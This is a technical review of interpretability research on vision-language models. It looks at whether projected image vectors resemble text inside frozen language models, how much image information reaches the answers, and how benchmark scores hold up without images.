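| LLaVA-Bench, overall | 50.3 | 57.2 | 61.8 | 59.8 |
| GQA | 39.6 | not reported | 62.0 | 49.5 |
| POPE, accuracy | 72.6 | 69.2 | 87 | 86 |

Reconstruction error is an imperfect measure of resemblance because it grows with the square of a vector's length. Suppose the autoencoder misses a tenth of every vector. The squared error is then 1 for a text vector of length 10 and 100 for an image vector of length 100, although the text features fit both equally well. Krojer and colleagues found that image vectors in their systems were often ten to a hundred times as long as text vectors. They did not test Gemma, but long image vectors could also cause some of its high early error.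 The match between descriptions and pictures doesn't depend on length in this way, and it also rose steeply in the middle to late layers, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### A language model in which image vectors never converge

*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, May 2026) repeated these measurements with more models. It used linear projections to connect CLIP and two encoders trained on images alone, DINOv2 and I-JEPA, to each of three frozen language models. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, image vectors again came to resemble text only in the later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B they never did. Reconstruction error and the share of active features stayed high in every layer, and few of the strongest features had descriptions that fitted the picture.

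Yet the Llama systems could answer questions about pictures. With DINOv2, the Llama system scored 41.0 on GQA and 76.6 on POPE, compared with 43.5 and 76.6 for Gemma-2-2B. An image prompt can therefore be useful to a language model even if its vectors never resemble text when analyzed with a sparse autoencoder, as the soft-prompt view would suggest. But Llama-3.1-8B did no better than Gemma-2-2B despite being about four times the size, and Gemma-2-9B, which is closer to Llama in size, scored 47.4 and 83.8. Perhaps Llama would have done better if its image vectors had resembled text.

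Benchmark scores for such systems vary a good deal between training runs, so small differences in score between language models are weak evidence that one works better than another. Kravets and colleagues followed Venhoff and colleagues' recipe for CLIP and Gemma-2-2B, but their version scored 81.6 on POPE, compared with 72.6 for the original, and 38.6 on LLaVA-Bench, compared with 50.3.

### Comparing image vectors with words in context

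Krojer and colleagues suspected that earlier methods had compared image vectors with the wrong vectors. Schwettmann and colleagues compared them with the language model's table of input vectors, which has one vector per token regardless of context. Another common method, the logit lens, multiplies an internal vector by the output matrix to see which next token it makes most likely. But after a few layers, a language model's vector for "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and one about money. An image vector might resemble one of these contextual vectors without resembling the table's entry for "bank".

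The LatentLens method runs 2.99 million short descriptions of parts of pictures through the language model. It stores the vectors of the individual tokens at eight layers, with up to 20 contexts for each token. It then finds the five stored vectors most similar to an image vector. For a patch showing a church tower, one match was the word "clocks" in "large tower with clocks".

GPT-5 judged whether each image vector was readable. GPT-5 received the picture with the patch marked, together with the five words, and counted the vector as readable if at least one word named something in the patch, a related idea, or something elsewhere in the picture. Its judgments agreed with those of human annotators in 84 per cent of 1,020 cases.

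LatentLens made 68 per cent of image vectors readable, averaged over 15 systems and all the layers examined, compared with 32 per cent for the input table and 24 per cent for the logit lens. In almost all of the nine systems with a frozen encoder and a frozen language model, LatentLens made 60 to 85 per cent of the vectors readable at every layer, including the input.

The standard for "readable" is lenient. If each of the five words had only an independent 20 per cent chance of fitting, at least one would fit for $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67 per cent, of patches. The descriptions are also all about pictures, so the candidate words mostly name visible things, whereas a model's vocabulary includes fragments of code and words in many languages. A projection trained for only 100 steps provides a useful baseline. About 12 per cent of its vectors were readable, and the improvement over that is large. Applying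 LatentLens to random vectors, as Schwettmann and colleagues did with the input table, would give a cleaner baseline.

### Input vectors that resemble middle-layer text

LatentLens can also show which layer's text an image vector most resembles. Even at the input, image vectors were closest to text from the middle layers, typically 8 to 16, rather than text from the first layers. With the language model OLMo-7B and the encoder SigLIP, most of the nearest neighbours at the input came from layer 8. With Qwen2-7B and SigLIP, the nearest text came from layer 16 at every stage of processing. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap, and they also found it in all six off-the-shelf systems. Their stored vectors begin at layer 1, so the comparison leaves out the input table.

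They suggest that the encoder and projection have already done the processing that a language model's early layers do for text. The embedding table's entry for "bank" contains nothing about the surrounding words, but an encoder's vector for a patch already contains information from the rest of the picture. In line with this, image vectors in the frozen systems changed little as they passed through the language model. Their cosine similarity to their starting values often stayed above 0.8 up to the middle layers, while for text it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4.

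Image vectors may also change so little because they are long. Language models of this type rescale a vector before each computation, so a layer adds about as much to a long vector as to a short one. Suppose a layer adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to the existing one. A text vector of length 5 then has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to its earlier self, while an image vector of length 100 has a similarity of 0.999. The differences between models fit this explanation. Image vectors were comparatively short in OLMo, and from about layer 8 they resembled text from the same layer. They were much longer in Llama 3 and Qwen2, where some systems' image vectors stayed closest to text from one fixed layer throughout. Length doesn't explain why image vectors start near middle-layer text.

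### DINOv2 and the linear projection

The DINOv2 results matter most for the shared-structure view because DINOv2 learned from images alone. Its vectors were about as readable as those of the two encoders trained with captions. With Llama 3, LatentLens made 77 per cent of DINOv2's vectors readable, compared with 62 per cent of SigLIP's.

DINOv2's captions were much worse, however, scoring 4.3 to 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, while those from CLIP and SigLIP scored 6.6 to 7.1. A vector can count as readable even if it matches only a very general word. For a picture containing written words, the nearest neighbours of CLIP's vectors were those words, while DINOv2's were generic terms such as "screenshot".

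The projection in these main experiments was a three-layer nonlinear network, which could rearrange concepts in ways that a linear map cannot. Krojer and colleagues checked whether this mattered by changing one thing at a time in a single pair, CLIP and OLMo. The table gives the share of readable vectors and the average number of the five nearest tokens that stayed the same.

| Change to the original system | Readable (%) | Same nearest tokens (out of 5) |
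|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | |
| Different random seed | 72.7 | 2.5 |
| Linear projection | 72.1 | 2.1 |
| One-sentence captions | 69.8 | 1.8 |
| Language model also trained | 77.8 | 1.9 |
| Answering "top" or "bottom" instead of captioning | 38.1 | 0.0 |

A linear projection did as well as a nonlinear one, but only for an encoder that had learned from captions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a linear map makes an image-only encoder's vectors readable. The BEIT system that Schwettmann and colleagues studied has a linear map, and its encoder is image-only if they used the version trained without labels. Running LatentLens on that system would test this more directly.

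Two projections trained from different random seeds shared half of their nearest tokens, and Krojer and colleagues describe the rest as highly similar concepts. This is evidence against an arbitrary code. Kuratov and colleagues' memory vectors for the same passage, by contrast, often had little in common. At least with CLIP, training on the captioning loss seems to bring the projection to roughly the same region each time.

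For the last row of the table, the researchers trained the projection to answer questions about whether an object was near the top or the bottom of the picture. None of the original nearest tokens remained, and the few words that still fitted were general ones such as "upper" and "background". So a projection places pictures near the words that describe them when it is trained to produce descriptions, but not automatically. The 38 per cent also shows how many vectors can count as readable because of general words alone.

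Many vectors became readable early in training. After 1,000 steps, when the projection had seen about 8,000 captioned pictures, 67 per cent of vectors were readable at the input and in the first layer, but only 17 per cent were in deeper layers. By 48,000 pictures, about 75 per cent were readable throughout the model. This was far quicker than LiMBeR's training, although the captions here were much longer, averaging 167 words. The speed is consistent with an existing match between the image encoder's space and the language model's, but that match could have come from CLIP's own training on captions.

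### Why the studies seem to disagree

Schwettmann and colleagues found nothing readable at the input, Venhoff and colleagues found text features only around layer 18, and Krojer and colleagues found readable vectors throughout the model. Much of this conflict arises because the teams compared the image vectors with different things. A vector that resembles middle-layer text can be far from every entry in the input embedding table and still be close to the vectors that sensible words have in context.

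The sparse autoencoder is a stricter test than LatentLens because it has to rebuild the whole vector from text features, while LatentLens only finds the nearest text vector. For several of the frozen systems, the cosine similarity between image vectors and their nearest text at layer 16 clustered around two values, one between 0.15 and 0.2 and the other between 0.35 and 0.4. At a similarity of 0.4, the part of the image vector that points along its neighbour accounts for $0.4^2$, or 16 per cent, of its squared length. An autoencoder could combine several features to cover more than that, but a vector can still have a fitting neighbour and be mostly unlike text. This may be why image vectors in Llama models seem readable with LatentLens but never converge by Kravets and colleagues' measures.

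Results also differ between language models, even with the same method. When Krojer and colleagues used only the input table, 34 to 62 per cent of image vectors were readable in the OLMo systems from the input onward, but less than 20 per cent were in the Qwen2 systems. GPT-J may resemble Qwen2 more than OLMo. If so, Schwettmann and colleagues' result is correct for GPT-J but doesn't apply to language models in general.

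The percentages also measure different things. Krojer and colleagues counted patches, and one fitting word out of five was enough for a patch to count as readable. Venhoff and colleagues counted pictures, and a match could come from any of the three strongest features across all 256 image positions. Schwettmann and colleagues averaged automatic scores over lists of tokens, so an occasional fitting word would raise the average only slightly.

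Another problem with the logit lens is that it shows what the model would predict next rather than what a vector represents. For one patch of an image that contained written words, LatentLens gave "couch" while the logit lens gave "potato", apparently because the model was continuing the phrase "couch potato".

### Separate cones

Krojer and colleagues also cite Shukor and Cord (2024), *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, for the finding that image and text vectors occupy separate narrow cones inside a language model. Vectors in a narrow cone all point in roughly the same direction, so this separation would make every image vector more similar to other image vectors than to any text vector.

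This sounds incompatible with readable image vectors, but it isn't. Write an image vector as $a + x$, where $a$ is the average of all image vectors and $x$ is what distinguishes this one. Write a text vector as $b + y$ in the same way. Their dot product is

$$(a+x)\cdot(b+y) = a\cdot b + x\cdot b + a\cdot y + x\cdot y$$

For a given picture, the first two terms are the same for every word, so they can't affect which word has the highest dot product. The third term favours the same words for every picture. Only the fourth depends on both the picture and the word. If the two cones were far apart, the similarities would be lower, but the fourth term could still rank "dog" first for a patch of dog unless the third outweighed it.

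Krojer and colleagues are sceptical that image and text vectors lie in separate cones. Their first author had assumed this from earlier papers, and so put off checking the nearest words. Later experiments persuaded the team that such accounts were too simple, and the first author is no longer confident that the separate cones exist.

### What nearest neighbours cannot show

Finding the word "clocks" near an image vector doesn't show that the language model uses that resemblance to write "clock tower". The later layers may not use the part of the vector that resembles text, and may instead produce the caption from another part. DINOv2's results show that readable vectors can still lead to poor captions.

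When a reviewer asked how one could know that the nearest words influence the model's behaviour, Krojer and colleagues replied that they did not know. They had tried deleting either the more readable or the less readable image vectors to see which mattered more for captions, but some language models behaved strangely and the results were too preliminary to publish.

Schwettmann and colleagues provide stronger evidence on this point because they intervened in the model, but they chose neurons for their effect on the caption, not for their role in text. One could combine the two approaches by finding neurons that respond to the word "horse" in sentences, disabling them while the model captions pictures of horses, and checking whether the captions still mention horses. If they no longer did, that would be good evidence for claim 4.

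### Training image prompts to resemble text

Kravets and colleagues tried making image vectors resemble text from the start. To the usual captioning loss they added the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error in the first five layers of the language model, which penalised the projection for producing vectors that couldn't be rebuilt from text features. Image vectors then matched text on error and density from the first layer, even in Llama. With DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B, the strongest features fitted the picture about three times as often.

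The researchers tested the effect by editing image vectors inside the language model. To turn a cat into a dog, they added the direction of the text feature for "dog" to the vectors of the patches that showed the cat. The model's description changed from a cat on a couch to a dog on a couch. When they subtracted the "cat" direction instead, the model described a person sitting on the couch, apparently filling the gap with something plausible.

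Each edit was tested on 100 photographs and scored from 0 to 2. With DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B, the average score was 1.43 for removing an object and 1.46 for replacing one. With an ordinary projection, the averages were 0.22 and 0.06. This shows that a frozen language model can use text features to process pictures if training steers the projection toward those features. The ordinary projection's low scores are harder to interpret because Kravets and colleagues used the same step size in both cases. If ordinary image vectors are much longer, as they were in Krojer and colleagues' systems, the edit may have been too small to have an effect.

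The edits worked poorly with CLIP, even after the extra training. With Gemma-2-2B as the language model, the patch where a feature such as "cat" was most active lay within the matching object's bounding box 93 per cent of the time for DINOv2 but only 20 per cent for CLIP. CLIP seems to spread information about an object over the whole picture, so editing the patches that show the object often has no effect.

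The effect on question answering depended on the language model, as the next table shows.

| Language model | Encoder | GQA, ordinary | GQA, text-like | POPE, ordinary | POPE, text-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | CLIP | 43.0 | 41.0 | 81.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | DINOv2 | 43.5 | 42.1 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | CLIP | 49.6 | 44.2 | 83.1 | 76.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | DINOv2 | 47.4 | 47.3 | 83.8 | 83.2 |
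| Llama-3.1-8B | CLIP | 41.3 | 44.5 | 76.3 | 79.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DINOv2 | 41.0 | 51.6 | 76.6 | 84.2 |

Without the extra loss, image vectors came to resemble text in Gemma's later layers but never did in Llama. Adding it improved Llama's performance and made Gemma's slightly to moderately worse. This may mean that resemblance to text is useful but Gemma's later layers already provide enough of it. However, the extra loss also penalises very long vectors, and shorter vectors alone might account for some of Llama's gain.

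Park and colleagues had earlier used a word-matching loss to pull image prompts towards the vectors of real words. In tests with CLIP and a language model of 1.3 billion parameters, the COCO score was 51.7 with the captioning loss alone, 49.6 with the word-matching loss alone, and 69.9 with a weighted mix of the two. The word-matching loss applies only to the average of a picture's vectors, so the vectors for individual patches can still be far from those of any word.

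Park and colleagues also measured the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector, using a different language model. It was 1.378 before training, 0.972 after training on captions alone, and 0.725 with the word-matching loss. This drop is limited evidence that pictures match their words better, because a projection could reduce the distance to zero by adding the same vector to every image vector, even if pictures of dogs ended up no closer to "dog" than to other words.

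In a more informative comparison, Park and colleagues replaced the word vectors with 3,000 freely trained ones. Training still pushed a picture and its caption toward the same target, but the targets no longer stood for words. At the setting that worked best for the full method, the free targets scored 38.9 on COCO, compared with 57.1 for word vectors when both versions assumed that all targets are used equally often. The free targets did worse even than the captioning loss alone. This suggests that word vectors are better targets than just any well-separated vectors, though there were also far more of them, about 50,000 rather than 3,000.

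## How much of the image reaches the answer

An image prompt can resemble text and still convey little of the picture, as when DINOv2's vectors were readable but produced poor captions. The language model can also give a good answer while using little of the picture. To work out how much of the image reaches the answer, researchers have to separate what the encoder's vectors contain, what the language model can use after the projection, and what it would have answered without the image.

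Captions make these hard to tell apart because a language model adds likely details on its own. Suppose an image prompt conveys only "surfboard", and the model writes "a man riding a wave on a surfboard". If 100 test photographs contain a surfboard and 70 of them show a man riding a wave, a model that writes this caption every time is right about those 70. It seems to have recognised a person, an action and a setting as well as an object. The guess is apparent only in the other 30, which show scenes such as a board strapped to a car or a woman carrying one up the beach. Comparing the model with a blind baseline would not expose the guess, because without the hint of a surfboard the model would have no reason to write about waves.

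### Encoders compared with the answers built on them

Questions with definite answers are easier to analyse. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) measured all three quantities on six tasks that need no outside knowledge. They connected each of four encoders to the language model Vicuna, and they report that they kept the encoder and Vicuna frozen while training the projection.

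Three of the tasks involve matching. One photograph has a marked point, a second has four, and the task is to pick which of the four matches the point in the first photograph. The match may be the same part of a different object (semantic correspondence), the same spot in another view of one scene (low-level matching), or a part with the same function, such as a handle (affordance). Fu and colleagues read the answer directly from the encoder by picking the candidate whose patch vector was most similar to the marked point's. For the depth task, they trained a small network to estimate distances from the encoder's vectors. They then asked the connected model the same questions in words, once with the pictures and once with a blank image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the encoders.

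| Task | DINOv2, direct | DINOv2, connected | DINOv2, blank image | CLIP, direct | CLIP, connected | CLIP, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic correspondence | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| Low-level matching | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 |
| Affordance | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 | 29.5 | 17.1 | 14.9 |
| Which object is closer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 |
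| Which picture has the same art style | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 |
| Which picture shows a different 3D object | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 |

If $e$ is the direct score, $a$ the connected model's score and $g$ its score with a blank image, then

$$\frac{a-g}{e-g}$$

is the share of the encoder's advantage over guessing that reaches the answer. For depth, it is 19 per cent with DINOv2 and 2 per cent with CLIP. For art style with CLIP it is 31 per cent. On the matching tasks it is close to zero or negative, except for affordance with CLIP, where it is 15 per cent.

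The direct method had an easier job because the researchers specified which patches to compare and how, while the connected model had to find small lettered dots, interpret the question and reply with a letter. Some of the gap reflects the difficulty of following the task. But the connected model gave each letter about as often as it did with a blank image, which suggests that the pictures often had little influence on its answers.

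DINOv2 had the best direct score on five of the six tasks but never produced the best connected model. The scores of connected models, including BEIT's low scores in LiMBeR, are therefore a poor measure of what their encoders contain.

### Where the information stops

The projection could have discarded the details that the matching tasks need. Fu and colleagues checked this by applying their direct methods to the image vectors after the projection and in every layer of Vicuna. On the tasks they tested, the vectors stayed about as useful as they were at the encoder, though their usefulness dropped most sharply in the final layer. So the details reached the language model, but it didn't use them in its answers.

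*Seen but Unsaid* (2026) found the same pattern in newer models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families. It trained one probe on the image vectors around the points to be matched and another on the vector from which the model produces its answer. For semantic correspondence, the probe on the image vectors did better in all three models. In the Qwen model, the probe at the answer position scored 43.3 per cent and the model's own answers 43.8 per cent, so the information missing from the answers had not reached that position from the image positions.

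Image information seems to reach the text positions early in the language model. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) set every image vector to zero at a chosen layer of LLaVA-NeXT, whose language model was also trained on images. Doing this in early layers ruined the model's descriptions, but after layer 12 it had a negligible effect on their coherence. Coherence is a lenient measure, since a description can be fluent and wrong. Even so, a detail a probe can find at an image position in layer 20 may no longer influence the answer.

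Studies of geometry also find information in the image vectors that is missing from the answers. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) tested whether four models could judge how steeply a textured surface slants. The best linear readouts from their encoders explained 88 to 93 per cent of the variation in slant, and the projection preserved at least 95 per cent of that peak, but the models' written answers clustered around a few values. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that exact counts can still be recovered from the vectors that enter Qwen3.5-27B's language model. But most of the encoders it tested scored near chance on whether a silhouette was symmetrical or whether blocks of one colour were connected, so a better link between encoder and language model might not help with those questions.

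A failed linear readout doesn't prove that information is missing. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained probes to tell which of two objects was closer. In Gemma-4-12B, early readouts were only 62.5 and 66.0 per cent accurate, but accuracy nearly reached its ceiling after the language model's first layer. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that a language model can refine the visual information it receives, although some of what the model holds makes perception worse. These models were trained on images, so a frozen language model might not do as well.

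Models may leave details unused because they don't attend to the right part of the image, but the evidence is mixed. Fu and colleagues found no layer of their original model that consistently attended to the marked points. *Seeing but Not Believing*, which covers several major model families, found that deeper layers reliably attend to the relevant part of the image, often even when the answer is wrong.

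Even when a model recognises an object, it may fail to recall facts about it. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues) tested models on facts they could recall when given an entity's name. When the models had to rely on a picture instead, they recalled about half as much. This counts against a strong version of claim 4, because if a picture of a landmark activated the same features as its name, the models should recall the same facts about as easily.

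### The language model as a probe

Ordinary probes show what can be read from image vectors, which may not be what the language model uses. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) derives a probe from the language model itself. For a fixed question, it treats the model as a classifier whose classes are the possible next words. The question "Which word best describes the color of this object?" makes the model a colour classifier, and other questions make it a classifier of materials or shapes.

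They then replaced this classifier with a linear approximation. Let $\hat v$ be the average of the image vectors covering an object and $h$ the vector from which the model predicts its answer. For a given question,

$$h \approx b + J(\hat v - \hat v_0)$$

where $\hat v_0$ and $b$ are the averages of $\hat v$ and $h$ over a few sample images, and $J$ is the matrix of derivatives, also averaged over them. If $w_t$ is the row of the model's output matrix for the word $t$, the score of that word is

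$$z_t = w_t^{\top} J(\hat v - \hat v_0)$$

The score leaves out $b$ because $b$ favoured some words so strongly that the picture could hardly change the result. With $b$ included, "blue" started out about 33 times as likely as "red". For questions with no fixed list of answers, the researchers used $b$ only to restrict the vocabulary to suitable words.

The method also gives a direction for editing. Adding a multiple of $J^{\top}(w_{\text{pink}} - w_{\text{yellow}})$ to the vectors of a yellow taxi should make the model describe it as pink. The next table compares this direction with an ordinary trained probe and with the words' input embeddings, using Qwen3-VL-4B and the colours of objects in photographs. "Familiar" colours are the four used to build the probes, with 16 pictures each.

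| Test (per cent correct or successful) | Input-table vectors | Trained probe | Decoder-as-a-Probe | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming familiar colours | 51.7 | 55.0 | 72.5 | 90.0 |
| Naming other colours | 25.5 | | 51.2 | 72.1 |
| Changing the answer to a familiar colour | 6.8 | 26.0 | 83.5 | |
| Changing the answer to another colour | 0.7 | | 25.2 | |

Vectors from the input table identified familiar colours about half the time, but adding them to the image almost never changed the answer. Rajaram and colleagues found a similar result in LLaVA-NeXT. Directions computed from pictures of two ImageNet classes could make the model describe one as the other, while directions computed from the class names did no better than random ones. An image vector can therefore resemble the right word without the language model relying on that resemblance. This favours the soft-prompt view over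 the idea that image vectors work by standing in for words.

Success with unfamiliar colours doesn't favour shared structure, because the matrix $J$ would also give the direction for "pink" in an arbitrary code if the model decoded that code roughly linearly. $J$ records how the language model responds to small changes in its input. The result also eases a difficulty for the soft-prompt view, which requires soft vectors to keep their meanings when a projection adds them together. When de Senneville and colleagues edited a single attribute strongly enough to succeed 40 per cent of the time, the model changed its name for the object in only 4.7 per cent of cases, compared with 16.8 per cent for the trained probe.

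A linear approximation captures only part of what the model does. On open questions, its top word matched the model's answer between 28 and 38 per cent of the time, though many of the misses were close, such as "vehicle" for "car". The full model identified whether someone was laughing with 95 per cent accuracy, but no linear method got above 66 per cent. Averaging over all of a person's patches may have diluted the few that showed the face. The approach also worked on four other models, but less well on some. With Ministral 3 8B, it changed the answer to an unfamiliar colour only 9 per cent of the time.

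Qwen3-VL's developers trained its language model on images, so it may have learned to decode visual attributes in this orderly way. Computing $J$ for BEIT and GPT-J would be more informative. One could then check whether the directions that make GPT-J write "wolf" and "dog" are close together, and whether BEIT's vectors for the two animals are arranged the same way.

### Benchmark scores without images

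Much of a recent model's score on visual questions can come from the text alone. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four frontier models from 2025 on six well-known benchmarks, three general and three medical. Without images, the models kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of their normal accuracy, with a range of 60 to 99 per cent depending on the benchmark.

These percentages include lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no benchmark, a model that scores 70 per cent with images and guesses at random without them keeps 71 per cent of its accuracy. MMMU-Pro is a better case because, in the version used here, each question has four options. GPT-5.1 scored 76.0 per cent with images and 47.9 per cent without, so it kept 63 per cent of its accuracy. Subtracting the 25 per cent expected from random guessing leaves 51.0 and 22.9 points, which lowers the share kept to 45 per cent. That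 is still a lot for questions meant to depend on pictures.

Asadi and colleagues also state that, in every case, models' accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy that images added. Their counts from a later experiment don't quite support this. On the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro answered 37.9 per cent of questions correctly without images and 77.8 per cent with them, so the images added 39.9 percentage points, slightly more than half of the total.

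Researchers trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, still without images, it beat all the frontier models tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. It must have used patterns in how the questions and answer options were worded.

The wording of a blind test also affects its result. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it scored lower than when they asked the question without comment. On MMMU-Pro, it scored higher without the comment in 23 of 30 subjects and lower in 5. A blind baseline measured by asking the model to guess may therefore be too low, which would make the image's contribution look too large.

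Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models can answer without its image. This removed about three quarters of the questions in three benchmarks. On the remaining questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5 to 15.4 per cent, below the 20 per cent expected from guessing at random among five options. This score can't be used to measure what the model gets from images, because the filter removes questions on which a guess happens to be right and keeps those on which the obvious guess is wrong. Asadi and colleagues recommend the filter only for comparing the models that were used in the filtering.

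Claims about transfer are best judged by how much a connected model outscores the same language model without images. For Lee and colleagues' frozen 743-billion-parameter model, that difference was only 14.5 points on MMMU-Pro. The frozen Gemma system's benchmark scores would also be more informative alongside Gemma's scores without images, just as LiMBeR's baseline without images showed how little the images added overall. But a model that answers correctly without an image doesn't necessarily ignore the image when it has one, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim that it does.

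Changing the picture is a more direct test than removing it. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) altered classic visual illusions so that the correct answer changed, for instance by making two lines differ in length when they only look unequal in the original. Many models gave the same answer as before. The same approach could be used to test the surfboard caption. If someone edited the man and the wave out of the picture, a model that had recognised only the board would still write about them.

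### Stronger connections

In *Cross-Modal Projection in Multimodal LLMs Doesn't Really Project Visual Attributes*, Verma, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether training the projection further makes more of the image available, using four datasets from specialised fields. Fine-tuning improved the systems' answers, but it didn't make the relevant visual attributes easier to extract from the projection's output, even when only the projection was trained. They conclude that the language model, rather than the projection, represents those attributes.

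This could happen without any change to the language model if the projected vectors already contained the attributes. Fine-tuning could then move the vectors to positions where the frozen layers produce the right words. This explanation fits the soft-prompt view well. It is also compatible with shared structure, since the model might already represent those attributes at the new positions.

Neither a linear nor a nonlinear projection can add information about the picture, but a nonlinear one can separate classes that aren't linearly separable in the encoder's output. Whether this helps in practice seems to depend on the system. Eichenberg and colleagues saw no improvement in MAGMA, whose encoder was being trained at the same time and could have adapted to a linear map. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced LLaVA, used a single matrix, partly because it made experiments quick.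 The follow-up, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), reports that a two-layer network worked better. On one test of perception, the score rose from 809.6 for the original LLaVA to 1,355.2 for the version with the new projection, but that version also included earlier improvements, so the whole rise can't be attributed to the projection.

*Imp* (2024) describes how LLaVA-1.5 also trained its language model in the second stage of the standard recipe, while keeping its encoder frozen. Neither MAGMA nor LLaVA-1.5 therefore shows how much a nonlinear projection helps when both the encoder and the language model are frozen. The closest evidence comes from Krojer and colleagues, who found that linear and nonlinear projections from CLIP to OLMo gave almost equally readable vectors, though this doesn't establish that the resulting answers would be equally accurate.

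Comparisons that test changes to the language model are better matched. Eichenberg and colleagues trained MAGMA with and without adapters, using the same CLIP encoder and training images. The table gives results for the adapter type they chose for their final model. The question-answering scores are percentages, with four worked examples in the input.

| Test | What it emphasises | No adapters | With adapters |
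|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | general questions | 41.8 | 45.2 |
| OKVQA | outside knowledge | 16.5 | 22.5 |
| GQA | spatial relations and reasoning | 26.9 | 28.4 |
| VizWiz | photographs by visually impaired people | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | description | 36.7 | 37.1 |

Adapters hardly changed the caption score but helped with every kind of question. The largest gain was on questions that require outside knowledge. This is consistent with Ashok and colleagues' finding that models have trouble recalling facts about something from its picture, even when they can recall those facts from its name. The gain on spatial questions was only 1.5 points.

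Fu and colleagues compared the possible remedies more directly. Training up to ten free soft-prompt vectors on 1,000 examples of each task barely improved their models. They then fine-tuned the encoder, the projection and the language model separately, changing a similar number of weights each time. On most tasks, tuning the language model raised accuracy the most. It also made the model attend more to the marked points and reduced its bias towards particular answer letters. In low-level matching, about 49 per cent of the original answers would have had to change letter to match the true distribution. Tuning the projection lowered this to 36 per cent, and tuning the language model to 12 per cent.

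This agrees with the limit Petrov et al. derived for soft prompts, which can use a model's existing patterns of attention but can't create new ones. Training on text did little to teach GPT-J to compare two marked points in different pictures, and there may be no $W$ that makes it do so. Failure on such tasks is therefore weak evidence that the encoder and the language model organise concepts differently.

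The choice of encoder still matters after the language model has been trained. *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026) compared two systems with the same design and language model. One used SigLIP, an encoder trained on captions, and the other used an encoder whose vectors were not aligned with text. Probes were trained to predict the number of objects in a picture, their average size and how spread out they were, none of which the captions state. Between the projection and the language model's last layer, the probes became more accurate with SigLIP, while their accuracy stayed flat or fell with the other encoder. Training the encoder on captions thus seems to help the language model preserve even details that captions leave out, perhaps because its layers can process the resulting vectors more easily.
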